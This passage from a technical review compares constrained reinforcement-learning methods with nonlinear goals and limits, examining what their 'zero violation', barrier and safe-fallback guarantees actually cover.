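In the 2023 paper's one experiment, an agent moves across a plane from a start to a target. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. It earns reward for approaching the target and receives a penalty for entering an unsafe region in the middle. Two routes around that region give high rewards. The constraint is nonlinear and requires the agent's λ to stay within 0.2 of λ₀, the occupancy measure of a demonstrated path.

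Ying and colleagues divided the plane into 200 by 200 cells and used a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons. Each update used ten runs of 25 steps. The trained agent took the high-reward route closer to the demonstration.

This experiment shows little more than that the algorithm runs. The objective is an ordinary cumulative reward with danger subtracted as a penalty, so the only constraint is on similarity to a path. The paper doesn't compare the result with any other method, although a general solver could probably have found the exact optimum for a grid of this size. The theorem also requires that the network be able to represent every policy. A policy on this grid has 160,000 independent action probabilities, but if the network's inputs are the two coordinates, it has fewer than 5,000 weights and can't meet that requirement.

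The distance is also a weak measure of similarity on a map, because it ignores which cells are neighbours. A path one cell to the side of the demonstration can be as distant from it, by this measure, as a path on the far side of the unsafe region. If two long paths share no state-action pairs and neither repeats one, the distance between them is √(2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)). This is 0.32 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99, so a limit of 0.2 would exclude a completely different path in the first case but allow it in the second.

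The 2024 experiments use smaller grids of 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 cells, again with a cumulative reward and a maximum distance from a reference path. The agent learned faster with the running estimate than with fresh estimates from single runs. Averaging 100 fresh runs per update did slightly better, but used 100 times as much data. On the larger grid, the researchers tried 60 settings and reported the best 12. Their curves also average over settings with different limits, so it is hard to tell how reliably the agent met any one limit.

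### What "zero violation" covers

Both versions have a variant with "zero constraint violation", which tightens the constraint to g(λ) + δ ≤ 0 during training. The safety margin δ shrinks like T^(−1/3), or like T^(−1/2) for strongly concave objectives, and is large enough to absorb the violations that the original theorem allows.

But the theorem concerns the sum of g over all rounds, so cautious policies can cancel out unsafe ones, as in the oscillating methods that Müller and colleagues describe. If the limit on speeding were 50%, a policy that never speeds (0.5 below the limit) would offset one that always speeds (0.5 above it).

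The mixture of all the policies meets the limit. Because g is convex, its value at the average λ is at most the average of its values for the separate policies, and that average is at most zero. The single policy recovered from the average λ therefore meets the limit too, but averaging the networks' weights would not give the same guarantee. A safe final mixture may be enough for a car that trains in a simulator, if a limit on expected cost is enough. A car that learns on the road would already have driven with the unsafe policies.

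Choosing δ is also difficult. It must be smaller than the margin ξ of the known safe policy, and its formula contains constants that a designer would rarely know. Under the proven bounds, the speeding agent would need more than 10,000 rounds before a suitable δ exists.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the limits in a similar way for ordinary constrained MDPs. Its method needs about ε^(−2) samples, while the best earlier method with zero violation needed about ε^(−5). For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 samples instead of 10 billion. But the method updates a full table of λ and requires a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. It also returns an average over training, so its zero violation again concerns the final policy. A later extension by the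 same researchers covers concave goals and limits.

A logarithmic barrier can keep the policies safe during training as well. Ying and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Ni and Kamgarpour that adds η log(−cost) to the cumulative reward, where the cost is negative while the policy is within the limit. In the original fast-or-slow problem, the agent would maximise p + η log(0.3 − p), which is highest at p = 0.3 − η. The score falls without bound as p approaches 0.3, so an agent that starts within the limit and takes careful steps never crosses it. The barrier replaces the explicit limit and so turns a constrained MDP into a convex MDP.

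### A known safe policy as a fallback

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during training meets the limits. The agent has several goals, such as speed and energy use, and minimises a smooth version of the largest weighted shortfall from what a safe policy could achieve on each goal. This objective is convex in λ, and the limits are linear.

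The agent must start with a policy known to be strictly safe. For a car, this could be a cautious rule-based controller. In each episode, the algorithm computes a promising new policy and a pessimistic estimate of its cost, then chooses at random, with weighted probabilities, between the new policy and the safe one. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe policy costs 0.1 and the new one costs at most 0.5. Following the safe policy with probability (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 1/2 then keeps the expected cost at or below 0.3.

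The guarantee applies to the policy with the coin toss included. If the toss selects the new policy, the agent follows it for the whole episode, at an expected cost of up to 0.5. The paper also covers limits on individual steps, but these too bound the average cost at that step over many runs, so a single run can exceed either kind of limit.

The safe policy's margin determines how fast the agent learns. Halving the margin can require 16 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it first has to measure that cost. This can take about 3,600 episodes with one limit, costs of at most 1, a margin of 0.2, a million planned episodes and a 5% allowed chance of failure. If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error, and the guarantee allows a fixed total amount of violation while it searches.

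### Convex sets, large state spaces and uncertain goals

The limit in the navigation task is an example of a more general kind, which Ying and colleagues take from *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi et al., 2019). The designer specifies a convex set C of acceptable behaviour and requires the distance from λ to C to be at most d₀. The set can be a single λ, as in the navigation task, or a range, such as speeding between 10% and 30% of the time. The distance to a convex set is always convex, so the theory covers such limits.

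A method that only finds a point in a convex set can also maximize a concave objective f. Adding the constraint f(λ) ≥ v keeps the set convex, and v is then raised until no policy satisfies all the constraints.

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it also has to explore. A 2020 algorithm by Brantley and colleagues explores optimistically, acting as if the most favourable model consistent with the data were true. According to Bai and colleagues, the algorithm extends to concave goals with convex limits.

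*Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies optimism to continuous states, where λ cannot be stored in a table. It describes each policy by the expected values of a limited number of features, much as Abbeel and Ng did for imitation, and lets both the objective and the constraint be nonlinear in these values. The average errors shrink like 1/√T. But each round requires finding the best policy under the most favourable model, and the proof assumes that some procedure can do this.

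Their measure of violation is also more lenient than Ying and colleagues' measure, because it evaluates g once, for the mixture of all policies. Suppose an agent must go fast between 40% and 60% of the time, and training alternates between always fast and always slow. Each policy misses the permitted range by 0.4, so the average violation is 0.4, but the mixture goes fast half the time and has no violation.

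*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* does not rely on the assumed planning procedure. It requires known features that determine the transitions through a small matrix of unknown numbers. It needs about ε^(−4) samples when it collects fresh runs in each round. Reusing old runs reduces this to about ε^(−2), apart from an error that depends on the policy class. The method has no explicit constraints, so limits can enter only as penalties in the objective. Its main assumption is that the temporary reward for a state-action pair depends only on the time spent on that pair. A penalty for staying too long in one state can satisfy this, but a squared penalty on the total cost across many states does not.

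Milosevic and Scherf handle convex limits by using a linear approximation of the goal and limits. To keep the approximation accurate, they make each update small, measured by the change in λ rather than in the network's weights. They leave proofs of convergence to future work. In their example, on a 5-by-5 grid, an agent learns two policies that differ as much as possible while their behaviour stays within 0.1 bits of a given policy's. The method came close to the best solution. Because the goal is to maximise a convex measure of diversity, suboptimal local maxima are possible even in terms of λ, and the theory of convex MDPs would not apply.

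The designer may also get the goal slightly wrong. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy for the least favourable goal in a given set. Ordinary linear limits fit this framework if the penalty weights μ are treated as the uncertain quantities. But one of their two algorithms assumes that the score is strongly concave in the uncertain quantities, and a penalised score doesn't meet this assumption because it is linear in μ. For neural networks, the algorithms are guaranteed only to reach points where small changes bring little improvement.

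The approaches compare as follows.

| Source | Goal | Limits | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Concave | Convex | Average over all rounds |
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 version | Linear | Linear | Final averaged policy |
| Li and colleagues, *Double Duality* | Concave | Convex | Mixture of all policies |
| *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | Concave | Penalties only | Score of the mixture |
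| Milosevic and Scherf | Any smooth function | Convex | No convergence proof |
| Liu and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear | Local solutions |
| Li and colleagues, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Concave | Linear | Every policy used in training |

None of these methods both allows nonlinear limits and provides a guarantee for every policy during training. The April 2026 penalty method comes closer because it allows convex limits and its guarantee covers the last policy.

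The tests with nonlinear limits use small problems. The navigation task has 200,000 state-action pairs, and Milosevic and Scherf's grid has 25 cells. Liu and colleagues tested their method on a much larger problem, the safety training of a language model, but their framework treats safety limits as linear costs. Yang and Spaan's robot car task resembles driving more than any of the grids do, but its limit is also linear.
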